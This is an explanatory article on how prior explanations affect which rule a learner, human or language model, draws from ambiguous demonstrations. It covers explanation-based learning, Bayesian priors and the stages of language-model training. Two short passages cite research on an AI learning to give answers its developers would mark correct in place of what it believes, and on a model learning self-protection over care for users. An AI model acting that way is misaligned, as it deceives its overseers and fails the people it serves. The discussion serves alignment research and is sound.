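# How prior explanations decide which rule a model extracts from demonstrations

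## Why the same demonstrations fit many rules

Learning from demonstrations means working out how to act in new cases from examples of the right action in old ones. An apprentice learns a trade largely this way. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn in part this way. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good reply, and adjust the model until it gives similar replies. Each pair is a *demonstration*. The *rule* is whatever policy or value the learner takes from the demonstrations and applies to new cases.

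A set of demonstrations nearly always fits more than one rule. Two rules can give the same answer for every example in the set but different answers for the next case. Learners still settle on a rule, so something besides the demonstrations must affect the choice. It might be a *prior explanation*, an account of why the behaviour is right or what purpose it serves, learned before the demonstrations. Computer scientists and psychologists have studied such explanations since the 1980s, and at least one AI company, Anthropic, now trains its models on them, hoping to influence which values the models learn.

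### A shop that gives refunds

Suppose a shop manager is teaching a new assistant to decide refund requests, and only three yes-or-no facts could matter: whether the item is unopened, whether it cost under £50, and whether the customer returned it within 30 days. These facts combine into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of request. A rule assigns approval or refusal to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, most of them arbitrary lists that no shop would use.

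The manager's demonstrations cover only two of the eight kinds of request. Those with all three features get a refund, and those with none do not. The other six kinds are left open, so 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit. These include "approve if unopened", "approve if cheap", "approve if any two of the three hold" and many less natural rules. For each of the six unseen kinds, exactly 32 of the 64 rules lead to approval and 32 to refusal, so an assistant that treated all the rules as equally good would have no basis for choosing.

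Suppose the manager adds a purpose, that returned goods must be resalable. Ordinary knowledge says that a broken seal stops the shop selling an item as new, while its price and date of return do not. Together, these point to the first feature and so to the resale rule, "approve exactly when the item is unopened". If the manager had instead said that examining cheap returns costs more than it saves, the assistant would have used the second feature to infer the price rule, "approve exactly when the item cost under £50". That remark gives a reason only to approve cheap items, and an expensive one might pass inspection. But the manager refused some expensive items, and refusing all of them is the simplest way to complete the rule.

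| Unopened | Under £50 | Within 30 days | Demonstration | Resale rule | Price rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | none | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | none | approve | refuse |
| yes | no | no | none | approve | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | none | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | no | none | refuse | approve |
| no | no | yes | none | refuse | refuse |
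| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |

A customer comes in late with an opened item that cost £12. The answer is no under the resale rule and yes under the price rule. This is a *discriminating case* because the competing rules give different answers, whereas in an *ambiguous case* they give the same answer. The table has four kinds of each for these two rules, and both of the manager's demonstrations are ambiguous. Whether a case is ambiguous depends on which rules are being compared. An unopened, cheap, late item is ambiguous between the resale rule and the price rule, but it would distinguish either of them from a rule about the 30 days.

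### Why more of the same does not help

Ten thousand more refunds for unopened, cheap, prompt returns would still leave 64 possible rules, because all 64 already predict those refunds. Only a new kind of request reduces the number, and each one halves it. Once the demonstrations cover all eight kinds, a single rule remains, but there is no new kind of request left to apply it to.

Three features is also very few. Adding a fourth, whether the customer paid by card, gives 16 kinds of request and 65,536 possible rules. Demonstrations covering two of those kinds still leave 16,384 rules that fit. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million kinds of request.

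A teacher who can supply a demonstration that distinguishes between the rules can solve this problem. One refund for an opened, cheap, late item, for example, eliminates the resale rule. But the teacher has to foresee which rules the learner might confuse. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, point out that developers cannot demonstrate every behaviour they want in every setting where people will use a model. They distinguish two ways the later stages of training can then go wrong. The training cases may cover too few situations, or the data may fit more than one motivation even in the situations they cover, and the refund demonstrations have both faults.

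Perfect feedback does not remove the difficulty either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. Its developers can check answers about temperature but have no record of whether the sun was shining, which the system may be able to infer. Such a system could learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the developers would mark as true. Both policies earn full marks as long as the developers mark correctly. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even when all the training feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how likely a dishonest system is, and a learner might tend towards honesty for reasons other than the feedback.

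### Every learner leans somewhere

Machine learning researchers call such a leaning a *bias*. Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples. The term is not a criticism here. The even split of 32 against 32 shows that a learner without a bias can repeat what it has seen but has no grounds for any answer to a new case. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" raises the same problem for all prediction from past experience.

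Even mild biases can eliminate most of the candidate rules. If the assistant assumes that having one of the three features can never count against a customer, only 18 of the 64 rules remain. If it assumes that only one feature matters, three remain. The resale rule and the price rule fit both assumptions, so a strong general preference for sensible or simple rules may still not decide the case of the £12 item.

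A bias can also enter before learning starts, through the description of the examples. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, observe that designers of learning programs typically build it in by supplying only the features they presume relevant. The refund example had this bias, since it listed three features and left out the colour of the box. The same paper contrasts learners that depend on inductive bias with learners that use knowledge of the subject to explain why an example is an example and to justify the rule they draw from it. Under the 1980 definition, such knowledge seems to be another bias, though an unusually well-founded one. The views set out at the end of this section differ partly on whether knowledge and bias are different in kind or only in degree.

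### How a language model is trained

Much of a language model's tendency to favor one rule over others that fit the same demonstrations comes from the text it has already been trained on. Training happens in stages, and each stage starts from the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that the previous one produced.

In *pretraining*, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining text for the largest of its six models and attributes most of the model's knowledge to this stage.

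*Midtraining* continues the same task on a smaller, more selective body of text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages, usually one that mixes specialised text with general text. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for midtraining, roughly an eighth of the amount used in pretraining, whereas Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used 100 billion after pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion. Both teams included some instructions or worked tasks, so there is no sharp boundary between midtraining and the next stage.

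*Supervised fine-tuning*, or fine-tuning for short, is the stage at which the model learns from demonstrations. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the aim as making the tokens of the demonstrated reply as probable as possible given the request. For a request *x* and a reply made up of tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, training adjusts the weights *θ* to raise

$$\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}),$$

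where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the reply before token *t*. Developers add this up over all the demonstrations. No other request enters the sum. Two settings of the weights that give the demonstrated replies the same probabilities therefore get the same score, however differently they would treat an opened, cheap, late return.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers or actions without being shown the right ones. A checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This stage usually comes last, as in the reasoning version of Olmo 3, where it followed fine-tuning and a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers. But the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first for its largest model, on five separate specialists, then merged the five into one and finished with fine-tuning on demonstrations.

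The fine-tuning score cannot separate rules that agree on the demonstrations, so which rule the model learns depends on the training procedure and the model's starting weights. In Liu, Neubig and Xiong's analysis, midtraining affects fine-tuning only by changing those starting weights. They fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter model on the same Python code after different midtraining. Prediction error on unseen code was 2.174 after ordinary web text, 2.175 after a mixture with mathematics, and 1.888 after a mixture with code. These results show that midtraining can improve the skill a model gains from the same examples, but they leave open whether it can change which of two rules the model picks when both fit the examples equally well.

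### Where an explanation can enter

Midtraining is the natural place for a prior explanation because what the model learns there is in its weights before it sees any demonstrations. In their ship-dispatch experiments, Baines and colleagues first train the model on documents about a set of principles, mixed half and half with ordinary text, then give it general training in following instructions, and finally train it on demonstrations of the task. The documents look like the articles and reports used in pretraining and contain no conversations between a user and an assistant.

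Demonstrations can also include reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on replies that set out both a decision and the ethical considerations behind it. Strictly speaking, such an explanation isn't prior, since the model sees it together with the behaviour it explains. Anthropic combines the two approaches. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company's announcement of the document describing the values it wants Claude to have, Claude itself uses that document to write training data, including material meant to help the model understand the document and conversations where the document might be relevant.

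Reinforcement learning has no such obvious place for an explanation, because it trains the model on a score. The practical concern at that stage is whether the model retains what it learned from earlier documents.

### When the demonstrations are meant to teach values

A shop that trains its assistant on the wrong refund rule loses some money and finds out fairly soon. Mistakes about values may be harder to notice, because the cases where the intended values and the learned ones lead to different behavior may be rare, or may turn up only in situations nobody tested.

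*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) considers what might happen if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in the unusual cases where this does not serve the person. The model might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. In most of these conversations, a referral fits concern for the user and self-protection equally well. In the unusual cases, a referral is evidence against concern for the user. A reviewer could therefore find every reply responsible even though the set as a whole teaches self-protection. Askell and colleagues present this as a risk they foresee and as one of their reasons for explaining the rules they want Claude to follow.

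Experimental evidence suggests that training a model on one value also shifts others, in ways that are hard to predict. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four open models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how far each run shifted the model's behaviour on a list of 66. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these shifts, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (zero means no relation and 1 a perfect match in order). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value was a better predictor, at 0.45, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for predictors of this type. So a developer cannot assume that training on one value will also strengthen another with a similar description. This result does not settle what happens when a model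 learns an explanation before it sees the demonstrations.

Different fields offer four views of what such an explanation does. In explanation-based learning, a branch of machine learning from the 1980s, the learner uses its *domain theory*, its general knowledge about the subject, to prove why an example qualifies, and the rule keeps only the features that the proof needed. On Bayesian accounts of induction, an explanation makes some rules more probable than others before the demonstrations arrive, without proving any of them, so the 64 surviving rules are no longer equally probable. Some psychologists who study concepts place the effect even earlier, arguing that a known purpose determines which features a learner notices and counts at all, so the learner may never consider the price of a returned kettle. On the associative view, none of these processes is necessary, because a learner that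 has often encountered refunds together with resale and unbroken seals will apply that link to the next request without working out a reason for it.

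## The view that an explanation proves the rule

An assistant who already knows why the shop gives refunds may need only one demonstration. Researchers in explanation-based learning wanted computer programs to learn the same way, from a proof of why a single example is correct. DeJong (1982) wrote in *Automatic Schema Acquisition in a Natural Language Environment* that an early version "is not inductive and so is capable of one trial learning".

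The view is attractive mainly because the learner can justify its rule. A rule that follows from the learner's prior knowledge is as well supported as that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues object that programs that only look for features shared by many examples cannot justify their rules.

### Four inputs

Mitchell and colleagues call their method *explanation-based generalization*. It needs four inputs:

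- The *goal concept* is a definition of what the learner is trying to recognise, in terms it cannot yet apply directly.
- The *training example* is one correct case, with a description of its observable features.
- The *domain theory* is the set of general rules and facts from which the learner can explain the example.
- The *operationality criterion* specifies which terms the finished rule may use.

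In one of their examples, a program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. Under the goal concept, *x* can safely go on *y* if *y* is not fragile or if *x* is lighter than *y*. The training example is a red box, with volume 1 and density 0.1, on a blue end table. The domain theory includes a formula for weight (volume times density), a rule that the object with the smaller weight is the lighter one, and a default weight of 5 for end tables. The operationality criterion allows the terms that describe examples, such as colour, volume and density, and a few others that are easy to check, such as "less than".

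Without the operationality criterion, the program would have nothing to learn, because it starts with a correct definition of safe stacking and could return that as its answer. It lacks a definition it can apply to the next box. The shop assistant likewise needs a rule about something visible, such as a broken seal, because nobody can see directly whether an item is "resalable".

### From one box to a rule

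The program then takes four steps.

1. It builds the proof. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the end table weighs 5. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table, so the stack is safe.
2. It drops the facts that the proof did not use. The colours of the two objects go, and so do the names of their owners. The box's volume, its density and the fact that the lower object is an end table remain.
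3. It replaces constants by variables. The box becomes *x*, the table *y*, the volume *v* and the density *d*. The number 5 stays, because it comes from the domain theory's rule about end tables in general.
4. It reads off the rule:

$$\text{Volume}(x,v)\wedge \text{Density}(x,d)\wedge (v\cdot d<5)\wedge \text{EndTable}(y)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{SafeToStack}(x,y)$$

In words, anything whose volume times density is below 5 can safely go on an end table.

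Step 3 requires more than replacing names with variables. *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer* (Mooney and Bennett, 1986) discusses a robot that goes from Room 1 to Room 2 and pushes a box back into Room 1. If the program only turned each room's name into a variable, the plan would work only when the box ended up in the room where the robot started. The robot's actions do not require this, and the correct generalization also lets it push the box into a third room. To avoid such mistakes, Mitchell and colleagues' program works backwards from the goal through the proof and collects the conditions that each step needs.

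The condition *v · d* < 5 best shows the method's advantage. A program that compared examples and preferred simple features would have to consider a vast number of simpler conditions before it tried comparing a product with 5, whereas the explanation leads directly to the condition from one box. However, the rule gives only a sufficient condition for safe stacking, and does not cover shelves or sturdy tables that could bear something heavier than themselves.

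### The refund example as a proof

Suppose the assistant's goal concept is "give a refund exactly when the shop can sell the item as new", and that under its domain theory unopened items can be sold as new and opened ones cannot. The manager approves an unopened, cheap, prompt return. The proof that this was correct uses only the seal, so the assistant ignores the price and the date and learns to approve every unopened item. This fixes the decision for four of the eight kinds of request and reduces the 64 surviving rules to 8. The refused request was for an opened item, and from the same kind of proof the assistant learns to refuse every opened item, which leaves only the resale rule.

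This depends on the word "exactly". A manager who says only that returned goods must be resalable has given a reason to refuse opened items, but an unopened item might still fail some other test, such as the 30-day limit. People would probably assume without noticing that being resalable is enough, but a program that accepts only proofs could not.

### Knowing which features matter

Let *B* stand for the learner's background knowledge, *E* for the demonstrations and *H* for the rule. In ordinary induction, *H* agrees with *E*, but *B* and *E* together do not entail *H*, so some other rule could still be right. In explanation-based generalization, *B* alone entails *H*. In an intermediate case, *B* and *E* together entail *H*, but *B* alone does not.

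Davies and Russell studied that intermediate case in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987). Suppose Bob and John own cars of the same make, model, design, engine, year and condition. If Bob's car is worth $3,500, John's is probably worth about the same. But if Bob's car is red, it does not follow that John's is red too. The two cars are equally similar in both arguments, so similarity cannot explain why only the first is good. According to Davies and Russell, the difference is that we know these features determine a car's value but not its colour.

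They call this relation a *determination*. In its simplest form, *P* determines *Q* when

$$\big(\forall x\; P(x)\Rightarrow Q(x)\big)\;\vee\;\big(\forall x\; P(x)\Rightarrow \neg Q(x)\big),$$

that is, when either everything with property *P* has property *Q* or nothing with *P* has it. The learner does not know in advance which of the two holds, and one example is enough to find out. Davies and Russell wanted background knowledge that would justify the conclusion without making the example redundant, and a determination meets both requirements.

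If the manager says only, "It all depends on whether the item has been opened," the remark identifies the relevant feature but not how it affects approval. Of the 256 possible refund rules, four are compatible with the remark: approve everything, approve nothing, approve only unopened items and approve only opened ones. The two demonstrations then narrow these four to one.

| Kind of learning | What entails the rule | Refund rules left before the demonstrations | Refund rules left after them |
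|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction | nothing the learner has | 256 | 64 |
| Determination | background knowledge and demonstrations together | 4 | 1 |
| Explanation-based generalization | background knowledge alone | 1 | 1 |

The last two kinds of learner learn the same rule, but they would have reacted differently if the manager had approved the opened item and refused the unopened one. An assistant who knew only the determination would have learned the opposite rule. An assistant with the full explanation would have found that the demonstrations contradicted it, and the method doesn't specify what to do then.

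People often have knowledge of this weaker kind. Davies and Russell give the example of nationality and native language. No theory can predict a language's vocabulary and grammar from facts about the nation, yet a traveller who hears one Icelander speak has a good idea of what the others speak. The strict logical form is false even here, because there are exceptions. Davies later proposed a statistical counterpart, "uniformity," in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988).

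### Whether the learner gains any knowledge

In explanation-based generalization, background knowledge alone determines the refund rule, so the demonstrations don't affect which rule is chosen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raised this objection in 1986. If the rule already follows from the domain theory, a program that derives it may become faster but has learned nothing new about the world.

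Mitchell and colleagues concede the logical point, and also that the method does not strictly need examples. An earlier program had turned general advice about the card game Hearts into usable instructions without seeing any hands that followed the advice. They defend the method by arguing that deduction can be hard work. Someone who has just read the rules of chess knows the best strategy in principle, since it follows from the rules, but still has more to learn.

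On this view, examples also have a more modest use. A program that tried to derive every possible cup design from a definition of what cups do would spend most of its computation on cups that nobody makes. An example of a real cup directs the program to a design worth knowing about.

The chess reply seems right, since every learner has limited time. It is less help with refunds, where the deduction takes only one or two steps. There the assistant gets the rule almost entirely from the explanation, and would have reached the same rule if the manager had explained the purpose and demonstrated nothing. On the strict version of this view, then, a complete explanation makes demonstrations unnecessary rather than helping a learner interpret them, though they can still hint at where to look.

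### When the theory is not good enough

Mitchell and colleagues say that for most real learning tasks it is unrealistic to expect a domain theory strong enough for a proof, and they describe three ways a theory can fall short.

A theory may be incomplete. Economics cannot prove that a particular share price had to double within a year, though it does suggest that the company's cash reserves might be relevant and that its president's middle initial is not. A theory may also be intractable. The rules of chess determine whether a given opening move is a good one, but no player or program could work through the proof. A theory may also be inconsistent. In the stacking example, the program can calculate an end table's weight from its volume and density or use the default of 5, and the two answers may differ.

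A theory can also be tractable and consistent but wrong. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, discuss a program that recognised cups from their function. It counted an object as a cup if it was an open vessel, stable and liftable, and it had learned from suitcases that handles make things liftable. A vessel with a suitcase handle over the top, like a small pail, meets all of these requirements, so the program can validly prove that it is a cup. The conclusion is false because the hand holding the vessel gets in the way of drinking. Adding "can be drunk from" to the definition does not solve the problem, because the program checks each requirement separately and the problem comes from how two of them interact.

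A demonstration can also have more than one good explanation. Suppose the assistant has heard both that the shop gives refunds on goods it can resell and that inspecting cheap returns costs more than it saves. The approved request was for an unopened, cheap item, so each remark explains the approval, but the proofs lead to different rules. The assistant can't choose between them from this demonstration alone. Later programs used more examples to make the choice. *Induction Over the Unexplained* (Mooney, 1993) describes one that searches for a small set of explanations that covers all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. If no example separates the explanations, however, the choice has to be based on something other than proof.

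### Explaining what an expert did

DeJong and Mooney accepted the general approach but thought Mitchell and colleagues' version stayed too close to the details of its example. Their illustration is a kidnapping story. John points a gun at Mary, drives her to his hotel and locks her in a room. He then telephones her millionaire father, Fred, who hands over $250,000 at a restaurant. The telephone call is part of the proof that John's plan works, because Fred has to learn of the demand. On their reading, explanation-based generalization would therefore produce a concept of kidnapping that requires a telephone, a daughter and a restaurant.

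Their own program, GENESIS, already had general schemas, or outlines of familiar kinds of event, for capturing someone and for striking a bargain. Once it had recognised John's actions as an ordinary capture, it could drop the gun and the car. It replaced "telephone" with "communicate", since a ransom note would have worked as well, and "father" with a close personal relationship. It had already dropped Mary's blue jeans because they did not contribute to the plan.

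DeJong and Mooney were particularly interested in programs that learn by watching an expert. Explaining someone else's solution is much easier than inventing one, so such a program can pick up methods it could never have devised. But it may also pick up the expert's bad habits. To deal with this, their method removes steps that do not serve the goal, such as an air traffic controller's trip to the coffee machine. It also replaces steps when the program already has a more efficient way to achieve part of the goal. In one example, an expert assembling a miniature bench moves a piece up, across and round in three separate operations, and the program learns to use a single movement instead. Such a learner treats demonstrations as evidence of how to reach a goal and may do something that nobody demonstrated.

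They also proposed a way to correct errors like the pail-cup. The program would keep its quick, approximate theory until a prediction failed, then go back through the proof to find the step that caused the failure. In 1986 they knew of no system that could do this.

### Using examples to choose among provable rules

In *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning* (1989), Flann and Dietterich gave a more radical reply to Dietterich's own objection, arguing that many explanation-based programs had already been making inductive guesses.

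One such program learned to solve integrals. From the example ∫5*x*²d*x* it proved that moving the constant outside the integral sign leads to a solution, and that this works for any constant times a power of *x* other than −1. It then adopted the rule that moving the constant is the *best* step for all such integrals. But for ∫0*x*⁴d*x* it is better to multiply out the zero. The program had proved that moving the constant would work, but had only assumed that it was the best step.

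The same gap exists whenever a learner explains a demonstration by its purpose. The assistant can prove that approving an unopened item is consistent with resale, but not that the manager approved it *because* it could be resold. A manager who cared only about the 30 days would also have approved it. An explanation closes the gap only if the learner is told, or assumes, that it gives the demonstrator's actual reason.

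Flann and Dietterich responded by giving examples more influence over which rule is learned. They compared three methods. Explanation-based generalization takes its rule from one example. A second method explains several examples and keeps the part their proofs share. Their own method, *induction over explanations*, starts with that shared part and then looks for regularities in how the examples fill it in. If every example cup has plastic sides, it adds plastic sides to the definition. With a small domain theory about cups, the three methods could produce 2, 3 and 58 different definitions, respectively.

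They tested the methods on five chess concepts. The most general was a check that forces the king to move and so allows the capture of another piece. The other four were special cases, including the knight fork, in which a knight attacks the king and another piece at once. Only induction over explanations learned all five, and it did so with two domain theories written by different people. The other methods tended to return the general concept, or a version of it with the wrong restrictions.

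In a fork, the piece that gives check also makes the capture. They failed because nothing in the rules of chess requires this, so neither domain theory could supply it as a condition in a proof. The program had to find it in the examples. A programmer could have added a suitable rule to the theory, but, as Flann and Dietterich point out, that would mean knowing the concept before designing the program that was supposed to learn it.

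Induction over explanations needs more examples than explanation-based generalization does. For the general concept, it needed 38 to be 99% likely to have exactly the right definition, whereas explanation-based generalization needed one. That is still few compared with what programs without a domain theory need. For the knight fork, induction over explanations had a 90% chance of being exactly right after 5 examples, while ID3, a standard program that builds decision trees from examples alone, needed 3,327 to classify 90% of positions correctly. These measures differ, but exact correctness is, if anything, harder to achieve.

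Flann and Dietterich attribute the difference to the way explanations redescribe the examples. The explanations describe a checking piece, a capturing piece and the directions in which they move, rather than a board with pieces on squares. A very simple method of comparing examples is then enough. Redescribing the examples is a weaker role than proving the rule, but the objection that deduction teaches nothing does not apply to it, because the examples supply information that the theory lacked.

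### Learning the parts that have no explanation

Even this method assumes that features outside the explanation do not matter. Many real practices have parts that serve no purpose the learner could work out. For example, the shop might accept returns only at the back counter, purely out of habit. An assistant who ignored everything that resale did not explain would miss this rule.

Mooney designed *induction over the unexplained* for such cases. The program sets aside the features that its domain theory can explain and passes the rest to an ordinary learning program, in this case ID3. In his illustration, the theory explains what makes something a drinking vessel but does not distinguish cups from mugs or shot glasses. After setting aside features such as handles and flat bottoms, the program finds that the cups are the vessels with a small volume. Given the same five objects, ID3 alone produces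 the rule that a cup is anything red, or anything white with a handle.

Mooney's larger tests used 289 cases of soybean disease and 226 of hearing disorders. He had no suitable expert theories, so he made some by learning complete rules from the data and deleting a fifth of the features in each set of rules. The damaged theories alone correctly classified 50% of the soybean cases and 39% of the hearing cases. Starting from the soybean theory, the program was about as accurate after 100 examples as a version of ID3 was after 200.

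This test favored the theories because they came from data that included the test cases. When Mooney repeated it with theories made from separate data, the advantage was smaller and eventually disappeared, losing statistical significance by 95 soybean examples or 110 hearing cases. This was partly because some of the new theories wrongly excluded genuine cases, and the program could not correct that error. An approximate explanation seems to be most useful when examples are scarce, and may become a handicap later if the learner cannot revise it.

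### People learning from one example

Psychologists have asked whether people learn this way too. In *Schema Acquisition from One Example*, Ahn, Mooney and colleagues (1987) found that people could learn a general plan from a single story, and that what they learned agreed with the predictions of explanation-based learning. In *Schema acquisition from a single example*, Ahn, Brewer and Mooney (1992) compared this account with learning from similarities among many examples. They suggest that similarity is the appropriate account when learners have no relevant knowledge, or when what they are learning has no explanation.

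A related experiment by Ahn and Brewer, which Mooney summarises, tested both kinds of learning on the same material. Participants read about the potlatch, a ceremony held by Native American peoples of the Northwest. A reader who knows something about the hosts' goals and customs can explain much of the ceremony as a way of raising the host's social status. Other parts are ritual and have no such explanation. Participants learned the explainable parts from one description but needed several to learn the ritual parts. Further descriptions made them more accurate and confident about the ritual parts, but not about the parts they could explain.

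We would expect this result if people had proved the explainable parts, since another example adds nothing to a proof. We would also expect it if they merely found those parts very likely after one description, since a second could then add little. The second explanation seems to fit better, because the participants rated their confidence, and knowing the hosts' goals hardly amounts to having a theory from which the details of a ceremony follow by logic.

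## The view that an explanation shifts the odds between rules

An explanation can support a rule without proving it. If the manager says that returned goods must be resalable, the assistant has good reason to judge returns by the seal, but a later demonstration may count against that rule. On the Bayesian view, a learner assigns a probability to each possible rule. The explanation sets these probabilities, and the demonstrations then revise them.

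### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman showed why a learner needs to favour some rules before the evidence can teach it anything. An object is *grue* if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same evidence, but they disagree about the colour of any emerald first examined after that date. Similarly, the refund rule "Approve unopened items until the end of the year and opened items from then on" fits every demonstration the manager gives this year.

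According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle points to a distinction between *projectible* predicates, from which we can generalise, and non-projectible ones. Goodman separated the two by *entrenchment*. "Green" is more entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in far more predictions. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, reads Goodman as trying to codify the inductions we accept, without justifying them. Dorst argues that the solution still faces a problem, because we have no better access to facts about which words are entrenched than to facts about which classes matter in nature.

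Entrenchment would count against the refund rule that contains a date. It helps little with the £12 item, since "unopened" and "under £50" are both ordinary descriptions.

Goodman's idea of *overhypotheses* is more useful here. Heit (2000), in *Properties of Inductive Reasoning*, describes them as general beliefs that guide inference without much specific content. For example, someone may believe that either all samples of a metal conduct electricity or none do, without knowing which. Davies and Russell's determinations express much the same kind of knowledge. Heit reviews an experiment by Nisbett and colleagues in which people heard about an imaginary island. After learning that one sample of "floridium" conducted electricity, people concluded that nearly all floridium does. They did not conclude that the Barratos, a group living on the island, are generally obese after learning that one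 member was.

Heit explains this by proposing that people start with different sets of hypotheses. For the metal, they consider only two, that all samples conduct or that none do, so a single sample eliminates one. For obesity, they consider a range of possible percentages, and one case rules out only zero percent.

### The refund rules in odds

Let *T* stand for the learner's background theory, including anything the manager has explained, and *D* for the demonstrations. For the resale rule and the price rule, Bayes' theorem gives

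$$\frac{P(\text{resale}\mid D,T)}{P(\text{price}\mid D,T)}=\frac{P(\text{resale}\mid T)}{P(\text{price}\mid T)}\times\frac{P(D\mid \text{resale},T)}{P(D\mid \text{price},T)}.$$

The left side is the *posterior odds*, the odds after the demonstrations. The first term on the right is the *prior odds*, and the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how strongly each rule predicted what the manager did.

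Suppose the two rules start out equally likely, and the manager's remark about resale makes the odds 19 to 1 for the resale rule. If these are the only possible rules, the resale rule now has a probability of 95% and the price rule 5%. Suppose also that the manager decides wrongly, at random, in 5% of demonstrations. An ambiguous case has the same probability under both rules, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the manager approves an opened, cheap, late item, that decision has a probability of 0.95 under the price rule and 0.05 under the resale rule, so the likelihood ratio of resale to price is 1 to 19.

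| What the assistant has learned | Likelihood ratio, resale to price | Odds, resale to price |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation only | | 19 to 1 |
| Any number of ambiguous cases | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| One approval of an opened, cheap, late item | 1 to 19 | 1 to 1 |
| A second such approval | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 |

With these numbers, the explanation shifts the odds by exactly as much as one discriminating case. Without it, an assistant would have reached odds of 1 to 19 after the first approval, and the explanation delays this by one demonstration. The explanation determines which rule the assistant infers only while the demonstrations are ambiguous.

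The error rate matters as much as the explanation. If only 1% of the manager's decisions were wrong, the first contrary approval would take the odds from 19 to 1 down to about 1 to 5. If 20% were wrong, each approval would divide the odds by only 4, and it would take three to make the price rule more likely. The calculation is only valid if the errors are independent. A manager who misreads the seal on one brand of kettle may make the same mistake twice, and the second approval would then add little evidence.

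So the number of contrary cases matters more than their share, and even 2% of a large training set can be hundreds of demonstrations. The formula also covers the previous section's learner, which treats the explanation as proof. That learner gives the price rule a prior probability of zero, so no number of demonstrations can make the rule more probable.

### Where the prior odds come from

The formula does not explain why the odds should be 19 to 1. One proposal is that people get such odds by counting properties they remember. In a model that Heit published in 1998 and works through in *Properties of Inductive Reasoning*, someone learns that cows can get a certain disease and wonders whether sheep can too. The person recalls, say, 20 familiar properties of animals, of which 14 hold for both cows and sheep, one for cows only, one for sheep only and four for neither. Before the person learns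 about cows, the chance that sheep can get the disease is 15 in 20, or 75%. Learning that cows can get it rules out the "sheep only" and "neither" hypotheses, which leaves odds of 14 to 1, or 93%, that sheep can too. The four properties that hold for neither animal do not affect this answer, because it depends only on the ratio between the remaining hypotheses.

Counting can supply the prior when the learner has met many similar cases. An explanation can also help someone who has met none, and then the prior has to come from somewhere else. Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Kemp (2006), in *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive learning and reasoning*, derive it from an *intuitive theory*, a person's informal understanding of how things in some domain come about. In their models, the theory generates both the hypotheses and their prior probabilities.

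They describe three such theories about animals. In the theory for genetic properties, mutations occur at scattered points on a family tree, so closely related species tend to share a property. In the theory for diseases, infection passes along a food web from prey to predator. In the theory for abilities such as biting through wire, animals are ranked by strength, and those above an unknown threshold have the ability. The third theory explains why people are more convinced that German shepherds can bite through wire when told that poodles can than when told that Dobermans can. Similarity alone would predict the opposite, because Dobermans are much more like German shepherds.

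Tenenbaum and colleagues report preliminary results from participants who had learned both a family tree and a food web for the same set of species. The tree model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' judgments about genetic properties but not with those about diseases, and the food-web model showed the reverse. Since everyone had learned both, the kind of property they were asked about seems to have determined which one they used.

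Commercial fishermen do this without laboratory training. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction* (Coley, Shafto and colleagues, 2005) describes a study in which fishermen and students saw pairs of sea creatures that shared either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta", and picked out other creatures likely to share it. The students went by biological similarity in both cases. The fishermen did so for the property, but they extended the disease to creatures that ate the infected pair, and not to creatures that the pair ate. Changing one word in the question changed the generalisations, but only among people who knew what the word implied. The manager's remark about resale likewise depends on the assistant already knowing how a broken seal affects an item's price.

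Tenenbaum and colleagues allow that a learner can acquire the theory itself from data or by instruction. A child who hears that dolphins are mammals can revise many expectations about dolphins at once. Such instruction is probably the closest parallel in their account to a prior explanation, since one sentence changes the odds on many rules before the child sees examples of them.

### When examples favour the narrower rule

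A child who hears the word "fep" applied to a basset hound cannot tell whether it means basset hounds, dogs or animals. If the next two feps are also basset hounds, the narrow meaning looks much more likely, because three basset hounds in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog".

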